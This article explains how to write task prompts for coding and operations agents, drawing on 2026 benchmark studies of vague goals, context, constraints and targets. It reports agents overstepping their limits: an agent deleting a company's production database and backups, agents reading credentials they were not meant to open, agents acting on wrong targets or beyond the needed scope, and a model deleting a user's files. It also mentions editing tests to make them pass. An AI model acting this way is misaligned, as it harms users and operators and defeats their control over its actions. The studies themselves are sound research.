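# Writing task prompts for coding and operations agents: goals, limits, tests and feedback

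## How coding and operations agents use a task prompt

A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, edit code and run commands, and it carries out a task that a person has described in writing. An operations agent does the same kind of work on running systems, such as restarting services, rolling back releases or raising a program's limit on computing power. People give both kinds of work to widely used products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The written description is called the task prompt, and it is often all the person writes before the agent starts. If they leave out something they meant, the agent must find it out, guess it or do without it.

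An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program around it. The model produces only text. The harness controls what text the model receives, runs the commands the model writes and passes back the results.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of OpenAI's harness. The harness first assembles the model's input: definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and finally the task prompt. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the input and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with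 no tool request. A single task prompt can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a small bug fix through the cycle. The prompt is "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts".

1. The model requests `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests. The harness runs it and returns the output: three tests fail.
2. The model requests the contents of `auth.ts` and of its test file, `auth.test.ts`. The harness returns both.
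3. The model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and then another run of `npm test`. All three tests pass.
4. The model writes a one-line report with no tool request, and the loop ends.

Six words were enough here because the project supplied the rest of the information the model needed. The test output showed what was wrong, the test file showed what correct behaviour looked like, and the rerun showed that the repair worked. In a project without tests, a model told to "fix the login bug" would have to decide for itself what counts as fixed. Even here, the prompt didn't forbid changing the test file, which could also have made the tests pass.

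The loop has no step that checks whether the work is right. It ends when the model stops requesting tools, and Anthropic warns Claude Code users that without a check to run, the agent can go only by whether the work looks done. A developer can cap the number of rounds or the money spent, but Anthropic's development kit sets neither limit by default. A cap also applies whether or not the work is finished, so a limit of two rounds would have ended the repair above before the edit.

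The task prompt stays in the input from round to round, alongside a growing amount of file contents and command output. When the input approaches the model's length limit, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may disappear at that point, and recommends putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code loads in every session.

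### One-shot runs and single passes

People use "one-shot" to mean two different things. In single-pass code generation, the model writes the code once from a description, and the user receives it before it has been run. In a one-shot agent run, the person writes one prompt and does not reply until the agent stops, but the agent may run the code, read the errors and revise as often as it needs to.

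An agent can take dozens of actions from one task prompt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs in which an agent received one bug report and no further help. The agents made 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a program that predicts flight delays and one written set of rules for improving it. In each run, the agent worked unattended for a single session and could try and score up to 40 versions.

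So the usual question, whether it is better to write one good prompt or to iterate, runs together how often the person writes and how often the agent checks its work. A single message can ask for a great deal of checking: "run the tests after each change and continue until they pass" is one sentence. What a one-shot run does lack is correction from the person. Running the tests can reveal that the code fails them, but it cannot reveal that the tests describe the wrong feature. Nor can the agent get an answer to a question, because a question to the user is itself a message without a tool request and ends the run. (Plan mode, in which the agent proposes a written plan and waits for approval, adds a second human decision, so a run that uses it is no longer one-shot in this sense.)

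Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they don't need perfect prompts and can start with a rough request and refine it. That advice is sensible for someone who stays at the screen, but someone who sends the prompt and leaves has no chance to refine it.

### Code changes and live operations

When an agent writes bad code, the mistake normally does not take effect right away. The change sits in edited files, where tests can catch it and a colleague can reject it. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can go back. Those copies do not cover changes the agent makes through shell commands, and Anthropic states that there are no such restore points for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems.

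Operations work consists mostly of actions of that last kind. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembles 69 types of routine task, including restarting a deployment, deleting stale branches (old parallel lines of development in a code repository), temporarily raising a processor quota and silencing a known alert. Each takes a command or two. The hard part is acting on the right object and no others, often without a clean way to undo the action. The paper cites a 2026 incident at PocketOS, a company that makes software car-rental businesses depend on. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it deleted the company's production database and the backups.

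A good final test can therefore make up for vague instructions in a coding task, but a check after an operation may only show that damage has already been done. The target and limits of an operation have to be right before the agent runs its first command. Whether the agent is doing operations work depends more on the command than on the job. An agent repairing code may have the password to a live database, and once it uses that password, it is doing operations work.

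### The parts of a task specification

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent needs to know into goal, context and constraints, and counts the requirements for completion as part of the goal. It helps to list the success criterion separately from the means of checking it, because a prompt writer can easily supply one and forget the other.

| Part | What it states | Example |
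|---|---|---|
| Goal | The result that the person wants | Let users log in with passwords that contain spaces. |
| Context | The files, inputs and facts about the environment that the work depends on | The password check is in `auth.ts`. |
| Constraints | What the agent may touch, change or access | Do not edit existing tests or add packages. |
| Success criterion | What must be true when the task is done | The password "a b c" works, and every existing test still passes. |
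| Means of checking | The command or procedure that shows whether the criterion holds | Add a test for that password and run `npm test`. |

The prompt "Make the page load faster" gives an agent a goal but no criterion for meeting it. Adding "The page loads in under a second" supplies one, but an agent that can't time the page can only guess whether it has met it.

A task prompt for an operation has the same parts. The goal might be to restart a service, the context might be that the service is `checkout` on the development cluster, and the constraint might be to leave every other service alone. The criterion could be that all copies of `checkout` show as healthy within five minutes, and the means of checking is the status command that lists them.

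Not all of this has to be in the prompt. Huang and colleagues class information by the role it plays, wherever it appears, and an agent can pick up context from a tool's description or a constraint from a standing instruction file. They also point out that users may lack the time or knowledge to write everything down. Anthropic recommends that a written specification for a larger feature name the files and interfaces involved, state what is out of scope and finish with a step that proves the feature works from end to end. This advice is based on the vendor's experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it largely overlaps with the table.

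### How studies score agents

Most experiments on task prompts take their tasks and scoring from a few public benchmarks. Many of them follow the model of SWE-bench (2023). Its problems come from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and each pairs an issue (a written report of a bug or a missing feature) with the code change that resolved it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, but never sees the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and must pass after a correct repair. Others already passed and must still pass, to check that the agent broke nothing else. The agent solves a problem only if every test passes, and the resolve rate is the share of problems it solves.

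Three benchmarks recur in the research:

- SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems, all from Python projects, that software engineers selected after reviewing 1,699 for unclear descriptions and unfair tests.
- SWE-bench Pro, which Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, introduced, has 1,865 longer problems from 41 code repositories, some of which would take a professional hours or days.
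- Terminal-Bench consists of varied command-line tasks, such as configuring a network or analysing data, each with its own isolated environment, a solution that a person has verified and tests of the result.

Researchers express differences between resolve rates in percentage points, found by subtracting one percentage from the other. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, an increase of 57 points. At that rate, older scores soon become outdated. The current version of Terminal-Bench leaves more room for improvement. The leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 67.2% on it, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

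Tests that check whether the bug is fixed catch more failures than tests that check whether existing features still work. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), which compared fifteen agents on 200 bugs in interactive software, agents that failed a task almost always did so because they had not fixed the bug. Each agent left the working features intact in 97.5% to 100% of its attempts, but the best agent solved only 59.0% of the tasks.

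Hidden tests can enforce requirements that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model could not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. After a similar audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are faulty and stopped recommending that benchmark. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports a task whose instructions asked for PostgreSQL but whose tests expected a different database language, Spark SQL.

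Comparing two prompts on the same tasks partly avoids this problem, since a test that nobody can pass counts equally against both. But a longer prompt may still win because it happens to mention the name that the tests require, which is little evidence of its value to a user who has no such test. Memorization can distort the result in the other direction. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce some SWE-bench Verified fixes from their training data, and that a model that had seen a problem was more likely to pass its underspecified tests. Experiments that remove information from those problems therefore probably understate how much the missing information would matter on a private project.

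The final result is not enough to judge an agent's run on an operations task, or on any task with limits. Huang and colleagues score completion (whether the agent produced the result) separately from compliance (whether it kept to the constraints), and count a run as a success only if it achieved both. In one of their tasks, the agent must set permissions on a folder. If it reads a forbidden credentials file along the way, it fails on compliance even if the permissions are correct.

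### Why repeated runs differ

The same agent with the same prompt can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on all 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the agent, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server groups requests can still change a token. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, then differed further because the agent had different material in its context. The gaps may be narrower today, since the three models in the study are well below the best of late 2026 and the strongest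 of them was also the most consistent.

Two measures describe this spread. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If an agent solved a task in c of m runs, then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a; researchers average the results over all tasks. With five successes in ten runs, the chance of success on one attempt is 50%, but pass@3 is 92% and pass^3 only 8%. For one of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the resolve rate on a single attempt was 34.4%, while pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. Someone who can run a task five times and pick the best result should look at pass@5. Someone who sends an agent to work unattended on a live system has more reason to care about pass^5.

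Chance makes small differences between prompts hard to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and a gain of 1 point takes about 36. The problem is worse on a single task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on their flight-delay task, and identical runs typically varied more than the averages of the six pairings did. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They varied the agents and models and kept the prompt fixed, but the same noise would affect a comparison of two wordings, so trying each wording once shows very little about which is better.

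## What information the prompt should contain

Researchers can find out which parts of a task prompt matter by removing one part from a task that agents usually complete and running the agents again. Two experiments from 2026 do this at scale. Huang and colleagues weakened the goal, the context or the constraints in a mix of office, programming and operations tasks, and checked whether agents broke rules. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) removed details from bug reports and feature requests. It did not check for rule-breaking, but it did compare its prompts with the ones developers really write, which Huang and colleagues did not do.

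### Removing the goal, context or constraints

Huang and colleagues adapted 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 20 from Harness-Bench, a benchmark that runs the same tasks through different harnesses. An agent might have to transcribe a recording, repair a Python installation or find a time for a meeting. For each task the researchers prepared a full prompt and six weaker ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They weakened the tool descriptions too, so that an agent could not simply read there what the prompt left out. Three of the tasks show what the changes looked like:

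| Part weakened | Full prompt | Ambiguous version | Missing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Count the lines in a file and submit the number. | Pick a suitable summary of the file. | Names the file but sets no task. |
| Context | Build a sales report from the authoritative data and submit it in a given format. | Build the report from whatever sources are available. | Also leaves out the submission tool and the output files. |
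| Constraints | Find three meeting slots without opening protected profiles or validation packets. | Bans only material that is clearly secret. | Contains no ban. |

The experiment paired each of five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) with each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each of the 20 pairings attempted all 7 versions of the 48 tasks three times, for a total of 20,160 runs, or 2,880 per version. Success again requires both completion and compliance.

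| Version of the prompt | Completed | Kept the constraints | Success | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 107,000 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 127,000 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 120,000 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,000 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 126,000 |
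| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,000 |

A few odd tasks do not explain these averages. Each weaker version lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks.

When the prompt left out the goal, agents failed to finish the task but broke no constraints in 80.0% of runs. When the goal was ambiguous, agents often tried a different job. Huang and colleagues looked closely at GLM-5.3 in Codex and found that it used a tool meant for some other outcome in 73% of runs with an ambiguous goal, compared with 5% of runs with the full prompt.

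Leaving the goal out of the prompt did not reliably reduce token use. The median run without a goal used 58,000 tokens, compared with 74,000 with the full prompt, presumably because many agents stopped early. But a tenth of the runs without a goal used at least 289,000 tokens each, and 82% of those did not finish.

Agents searched more when the context was ambiguous. They used 69% more tokens on average than with the full prompt and took 10.0 turns instead of 7.2. GLM-5.3 in Codex consulted a distractor, such as a similar file or a copy of the right dataset, in 75% of these runs, compared with 1% of runs with the full prompt. It still finished the task in about half of the runs where it consulted one. But across all pairings, success was 49 points lower than with the full prompt, so the extra searching mostly did not make up for the unclear context.

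Agents completed about as many runs when the prompt left out the constraints (77.5%) as when they had the full prompt (77.0%), but every completed run without the constraints broke at least one intended rule. The finished work may not show these violations. In one task, the agent had to create a bucket, a container for files in cloud storage. GLM-5.3 in Codex created it in all three runs with the full prompt and all three without the constraints, but without them it also read the account profile and the root credentials. In another task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a report on a website's access logs twelve times, six of them under ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were byte-for-byte identical, although the agent had opened secret security material in some of the runs.

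For all three parts, leaving the information out lowered success more than stating it vaguely. The difference was largest for constraints. Agents followed the rules in 46.6% of runs when the prompt contained a vague ban and in 4.7% when it contained none, so a general ban helps even when the writer can't list every forbidden file. Naming what is forbidden works much better, since agents given the full prompt followed the rules in 98.7% of runs.

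A model that does well with full information may do poorly without it. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with the full prompt, but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models across the six weaker versions. An ambiguous goal also made success less consistent. A given pairing succeeded on all three attempts at a task in 67.0% of cases with the full prompt, compared with 10.8% when the goal was ambiguous.

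### What the 0% shows

The zero in the last row of the results needs careful reading, because Huang and colleagues scored agents against rules that the prompt no longer contained. In the meeting task, the full version says that one tool exposes protected credentials and that the agent does not need it. The version without constraints offers the same tool as a way to get "the complete validation packet for this task" and tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that looks useful. An agent that opened the packet was following its instructions, and a new employee given the same message would probably have opened it too. The researchers' guidelines for writing these versions allow such invitations in other tasks as well.

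The 0% means that none of the twenty pairings finished a task without breaking an unwritten access rule when the prompt and the tools steered them toward breaking it. The only runs that broke no rule did not finish the task. The figure doesn't estimate how often agents break rules on their own initiative. It also doesn't show that they ignore rules, since they nearly always obeyed the written ones.

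This reading is supported by the 33 tasks in which the agent could reach both kinds of restricted tool in every version. On these tasks, GLM-5.3 in Codex exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with the full prompt, in 56 of 99 with ambiguous constraints and in 98 of 99 with the constraints missing. The agent's access stayed the same while the warnings in the prompts and tool descriptions became weaker. People who write task prompts often don't control the tool descriptions, which may sound as harmless as those in the experiment, so the place for the rule is the prompt or a standing instruction file.

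Other features of the design mainly affect the goal and context rows. Agents got no reply when they asked a question, and a run that ended with a question normally counted as incomplete. Agents asked questions in 31.8% of runs with a missing goal, and Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised the success rate for missing-goal runs from 12.5% to 36.6%. Agents asked in only 4.9% of runs with missing constraints, so the lack of replies matters little for the 0% success rate in those runs.

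The limit of 300 seconds per run was tight, particularly for agents that had to search for context. Agents ran out of time in 9.5% of runs with ambiguous context, against 3.9% with the full prompt. Excluding runs that hit the limit raises the success rate by at most three points and does not change which version of a prompt did better.

Under the strict definition of completion, an agent had to follow the intended workflow as well as produce the intended result. In one of the access-log runs, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed the output checks, but the run failed because the agent had skipped a required listing of the tools and opened a preview dashboard. Most users would not have minded. An agent that responded to "pick a suitable summary" with a sensible paragraph also failed, because the hidden task was to count lines. That is a fair measure of whether the user got what they had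 in mind, but it doesn't measure the quality of the paragraph.

The rows for missing goals also cover prompts that people seldom write, which give an agent a file name and a list of prohibitions but no task. The 25.0% success rate for the ambiguous goal is a better guide to how agents handle an ordinary careless prompt.

### What developers write

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on ordinary prompts from a public collection of coding sessions. The sessions come from developers who installed Entire, a tool that records conversations with coding agents and links them to the resulting code, and who chose to publish these records alongside their projects on GitHub.

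Kim and colleagues took an early copy of the collection, with 5,851 sessions, and kept the first request of each session if it asked for new code or help with a bug. That left 1,589 requests, more than half of which the users hadn't written themselves. Most of those were plans that Claude Code had written in plan mode, and many of the rest were text that another tool had inserted. Removing them left 718 requests written by people.

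They then used a language model, GPT-5.4, to sort the content of each request into fields. A bug report can contain a problem statement, the desired behaviour, reproduction steps (how to make the bug appear), environment information (such as the operating system and software versions) and additional information. A feature request can contain a problem statement (here, the requested feature), a motivation and additional information. Human reviewers judged 93.2% of a sample of these assignments fully appropriate. The researchers sorted the problem descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro in the same way.

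The two sets differ greatly. In 88% of the real requests, the user gave only the problem statement, or the problem statement with limited additional information such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions are that sparse. The real prompts were not especially short, at about 1,400 characters on average, but they rarely contained the fields that the benchmarks usually supply:

| Field | Real first requests | Benchmark descriptions |
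|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bug reports) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Reproduction steps (bug reports) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Environment information (bug reports) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (feature requests) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The developers in this collection are early adopters who work in public and agreed to have their sessions recorded. Companies with private code may have different habits. Even in the larger release of September 2026, which covers 707 repositories, up from 205, about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Because plans were removed, the 88% also leaves out people who work out a plan with the agent and then start a new session with it, and their prompts are much fuller.

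Users also say more after their first request. The September release contains about 229,000 user prompts in almost 18,000 sessions, or roughly 13 per session. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label how users responded to Claude Code, and found that in about 46% of prompts they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. One user pointed out a data field the agent had overlooked, and another reported that a feature was still broken after the agent had announced a fix. Many developers evidently describe the behaviour they want only after seeing the wrong behaviour, which they cannot do in a one-shot run.

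### Which details raise the resolve rate

To measure how much the sparse prompts hurt performance, Kim and colleagues chose 381 problems from the two benchmarks (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests) whose descriptions could supply every field. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences into fields and rewrote them in the casual, direct style of the real requests, leaving code and error messages unchanged. The researchers could then assemble several prompts for the same problem and score the results with the same hidden tests. In the realistic version, about three quarters of the prompts contained only the problem statement and the rest included some additional information, matching the proportions in the real requests.

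All seven models solved fewer problems from the realistic prompts than from the original descriptions, with an average loss of 6.4 percentage points. Losses ranged from 4.0 points for MiniMax M3 to 8.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The average loss was 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Six of the seven models also cost slightly more to run on the realistic prompts, so they seem to have explored more without making up for the missing information.

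A second experiment removed the fields of the bug reports one at a time, using four of the models: the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek V4, and the standard and Pro versions of MiMo V2.5. The table gives their average resolve rate.

| Content of the bug report | Average resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Original description | 56% |
| All five fields, in casual style | 56% |
| Without additional information | 54% |
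| Also without environment information | 55% |
| Also without reproduction steps | 54% |
| Also without desired behaviour, leaving only the problem statement | 46% |

Only the last step, removing the desired behaviour, made a clear difference. It lowered each model's resolve rate by 7.1 to 8.9 points, or 8.0 on average. The order of removal does not seem to explain this. When Kim and colleagues added the desired behaviour to prompts with various other fields, using the two DeepSeek models, the resolve rate rose by 6.4 to 10.4 points each time. For all four models, a problem statement with the desired behaviour also did better than one with additional information, so the gain does not come merely from giving the model more information.

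The size of the gain may partly reflect how the researchers built the prompts. SWE-bench Pro supplies each issue with a list of requirements that describes the behaviour the hidden tests check. Kim and colleagues merged that list into the description before sorting it into fields. On those problems, the desired behaviour can therefore include exactly what the tests look for, and a user's own one-line description may add less than 8 points. The finding is still plausible without this overlap, because a problem statement shows that the present behaviour is wrong but often leaves several ways to fix it.

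In feature requests, the problem statement already describes what the user wants, so there is less to add. Including the motivation raised the resolve rate by 3.4 points on average. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 7.1 points, the only statistically reliable gain for a single model, while the other three gained between 1.8 and 2.8. The evidence for the average gain is borderline. Its 95% confidence interval (0.2 to 8.2 points) excludes zero, but a separate test that allows for differences between repositories gives a p-value of 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A sentence of motivation is worth including because it takes little effort to write, but its benefit is much less certain than that of stating the desired behaviour.

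Writing style had no consistent effect. Rewriting the original descriptions in casual language without removing any information changed the average resolve rate by 0.0 points for bug fixes and by −1.8 points for feature requests. None of the changes for individual models was reliable. A user therefore gains little from making a prompt read like a formal issue report.

Removing the reproduction steps or the environment information also had no detectable effect, but this doesn't show that prompts can always omit them. With 192 bugs, the experiment could not rule out small effects. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the plausible range for removing the reproduction steps ran from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 3.8. Agents that lost the reproduction steps still had the error messages, which counted as part of the problem statement. Every agent also worked in a prepared environment with the right software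 installed, where it could check the versions and run the code. If a crash happens only on one customer's phone, the agent can't inspect that environment, so the details belong in the prompt.

Kim and colleagues say they did not test the leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. A stronger model may be better at inferring the intended behaviour from the surrounding code, which would shrink the 8-point difference, but it cannot infer a preference that the user has not recorded anywhere.

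### A bug report and a feature request, rewritten

Two problems from Kim and colleagues show how little text the useful additions take. The first concerns Sphinx, a program that builds documentation from text files. Apart from a pasted error message, the realistic prompt is one sentence:

> Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing.

An agent could read this in at least two ways. It could make Sphinx treat "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms, or it could make Sphinx merge them into one entry without complaint. Both would remove the error. A fuller version settles the matter:

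> Fix the error Sphinx reports for duplicate glossary terms when two terms differ only in casing. Sphinx should accept "MySQL" and "mysql" as separate terms and link each to its own entry. It should still report an error when two terms match exactly, including casing. Don't disable the duplicate check or edit the glossary to avoid the error.

The second and third sentences state the desired behaviour, including a case where the old behaviour was right. The last sentence is a constraint that rules out two shortcuts that would make the message disappear without fixing anything. The prompt has no reproduction steps because the error message, which the user should still paste, gives the agent enough information to build a small example.

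The feature request concerns Django, a framework for building websites. Its `runserver` command starts a local copy of a site for development:

> Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command.

The goal is clear, but the request gives no reason for it. Suppose the user's reason is speed:

> Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command. Our system checks take about twenty seconds and rerun whenever the server restarts after we save a file. We want to be able to skip them during development. Keep the checks on by default, and don't change how other commands run them.

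The agent can learn from the motivation, but not from the goal, that the option has to work on every automatic restart, because skipping the checks only at the first launch would save this user almost nothing. The motivation also helps the agent make choices that the prompt does not mention, such as how to describe the option in the help text. The constraint protects people who use the same code and never asked for the change.

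### An order of priority

Both experiments support describing the intended result in the prompt. When information was missing, agents in both experiments did more work but solved fewer tasks. The sizes of the losses can't be compared directly, because the agents were left with different amounts of information. In the experiment of Huang and colleagues, success fell by 64 points when the goal was missing, because the prompt no longer contained a task. When the bug reports of Kim and colleagues did not include the desired behaviour, the agent still had the problem statement, any error message and the whole repository.

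Context is worth including in a prompt when the agent has no way to check it. An agent can run a command to find out which version of Python is installed, but it can't tell by inspecting two sales files which one the company regards as authoritative, because both look equally valid. Studies of context appear to disagree, but they concern these different kinds of fact. Huang and colleagues found that weakening the context lowered success by 49 to 57 points, while Kim and colleagues found no measurable benefit from environment information.

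The two studies can't be compared on constraints because Kim and colleagues did not score them. An agent that read a password file while making a correct repair would have passed their tests.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check from a third experiment. It deleted details from tasks in three benchmarks and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On MCP-Atlas, a set of tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task with the full prompt. It solved 42.3% when the missing detail concerned the goal, 40.8% when it concerned the input (which file or system to use) and 36.7% when it concerned a constraint. It still solved 91.7% when the missing detail was background knowledge, such as the meaning of a jargon term, though the number of such cases appears to have been small.

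These figures support naming the inputs as well as the result, but they provide little evidence about access rules, because Pu and colleagues mostly use "constraint" to mean the parameters of a task, such as a budget for a flight or the measure that defines a "top" customer. They also chose their examples partly by outcome, and half of the MCP-Atlas set were prompts that agents had consistently failed. The drops therefore can't be used to estimate how often a forgotten detail will ruin a task.

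Removing information from prompts lowered scores by 14 to 24 points for four models on SWE-bench Pro and by 48 to 58 points for five models on MCP-Atlas. The drop was smaller on SWE-bench Pro partly because its set contained fewer of the prompts on which agents had always failed. The difference also fits the idea that a code repository supplies much of what a prompt omits.

It is safest to name the file in the prompt, because studies disagree on whether a vague detail is better than none. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues observed that phrases such as "the file" could be particularly harmful because the agent confidently picked a file, whereas leaving the detail out sometimes led it to notice that something was missing. Huang and colleagues found that, on average, vague details did less harm than missing ones.

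Taken together, the evidence suggests this order for a person with limited time to write:

1. **What the agent must not open, change or run**, if it can reach anything of that kind. A broken rule may leave no trace in the result, and agents seldom ask about rules they haven't seen. For work on a live system, the exact target belongs here too.
2. **The intended result.** In a bug report this means what should happen instead, and in a feature request it means what the new feature should do.
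3. **The inputs and the destination**, wherever more than one file, dataset or system could plausibly fit.
4. **The reason for a new feature**, in a sentence.
5. **Reproduction steps and environment details**, if the agent cannot discover them in the place where it works.

Huang and colleagues recommend the same first three items in the same order, but they inferred that order from their results and did not test whether following it helps. The best order also depends on what the agent can access. If the agent is fixing a bug in an isolated copy of a project, without passwords or network access, a forgotten prohibition can do little damage, and the intended result should come first.

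## Naming the target and limits of an operations task

On a live system, several objects often fit the same description, and an agent can change any of them with one command. UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 routine operations that Ji and colleagues published in July 2026, measures what agents do when an instruction doesn't make clear which object the user means.

### How UnderSpecBench varies the wording

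Ji and colleagues based each operation on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the manual of the tool involved. The tasks that destroy data, for example, draw on a 2017 accident at GitLab, a code-hosting company, in which an engineer deleted the production database. For each operation the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand, then produced 31 variants by swapping phrases. The variants differ in three respects:

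- **Clarity of intent**, at four levels. The clearest wording states the action in full. The others remove context and add hints that the system is in production use, so the agent has to judge whether the user wants it to act now.
- **Certainty of target**, at four levels. The clearest wording gives the full name of one object, while vaguer ones use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several.
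- **Blast radius**, at two levels. This means how far a mistake would spread and how hard it would be to undo. The instruction places the same operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings of each operation, or 2,208 prompts in all. The files, the tools and the correct action were the same for all 32, so any difference in results comes from the wording.

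The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without asking for approval. They used real programs such as `git` where these were light enough, and simulated versions of heavier ones such as `kubectl`, which controls clusters of servers. After each run a script compared the state of the system with a list of what the agent should have changed and a list of what it should have left alone. There were four possible findings:

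- **Safe success:** the agent did the intended thing to the intended object and nothing else.
- **Wrong target:** it changed some other object.
- **Excess scope:** it did more than the task needed. An overly broad command counts even when it hits the right object.
- **No action:** it asked a question, refused, or only described what it would do.

A run can count as both wrong target and excess scope. Every run in which the agent acted either is a safe success or violates at least one of these two boundaries.

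### Vague targets do the most damage

Ji and colleagues tested five pairings of harness and model. Their abstract gives a violation rate of 55.8% to 67.8% "of runs", but this includes only runs in which the agent acted. The rate across all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%.

| Harness and model | Acted | Safe success | Violation | Violations among runs that acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
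| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |

DeepSeek V4 had the most safe successes and also the most violations, because it acted far more often than the others. A score that counted only finished tasks would have ranked it first. (The paper also reports how often agents took no action, but those rates don't fit the rest. Added to the runs that acted, they come to between 115% and 121%.)

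The next table compares the two ends of each scale, pooling all five pairings. The last three columns cover only runs where the agent acted.

| Wording | Acted | Safe success | Wrong target | Excess scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: uniquely named | 70.9% | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Target: vaguest reference | 59.5% | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |
| Intent: fully stated | 72.3% | 50.9% | 31.9% | 47.3% |
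| Intent: least clear | 58.5% | 29.4% | 50.4% | 66.3% |
| Blast radius: contained | 65.5% | 42.4% | 37.3% | 54.9% |
| Blast radius: shared or production | 64.0% | 43.0% | 37.6% | 54.3% |

The 8.6% is less surprising than it looks, because an agent that picks one of several matching objects will usually be wrong when only the user knows which one is right. The 59.5% is more worrying, because it means the agent picked one anyway in most of these runs. Multiplying the columns gives the results over all runs, which were about 48% safe success and 23% violations with a named target, compared with about 5% and 54% with the vaguest reference.

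Unclear intent did less harm than an unclear target, probably because an agent that knows the target can often infer what the user wants done to it. But even when the prompt uniquely named the target, 31.4% of the runs that acted went beyond the necessary scope. That figure includes prompts with unclear intent, so a prompt that also states the permitted action should do better.

The stated blast radius made almost no difference to whether agents acted or how well they did. This was a mild test, since it compared only two levels and changed only the wording. Still, a writer who mentions that a system is in production can't count on that to make the agent more careful. The writer has to specify the extra care, such as a check to run first or an action to avoid.

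These results come from small or older models. Stronger models may guess less, but strength alone has not solved the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol, which says the model could assume that actions are permitted unless explicitly prohibited. One user lost almost all the files on his Mac after giving it full access. OpenAI says the later GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

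### Shared systems need a stated extent

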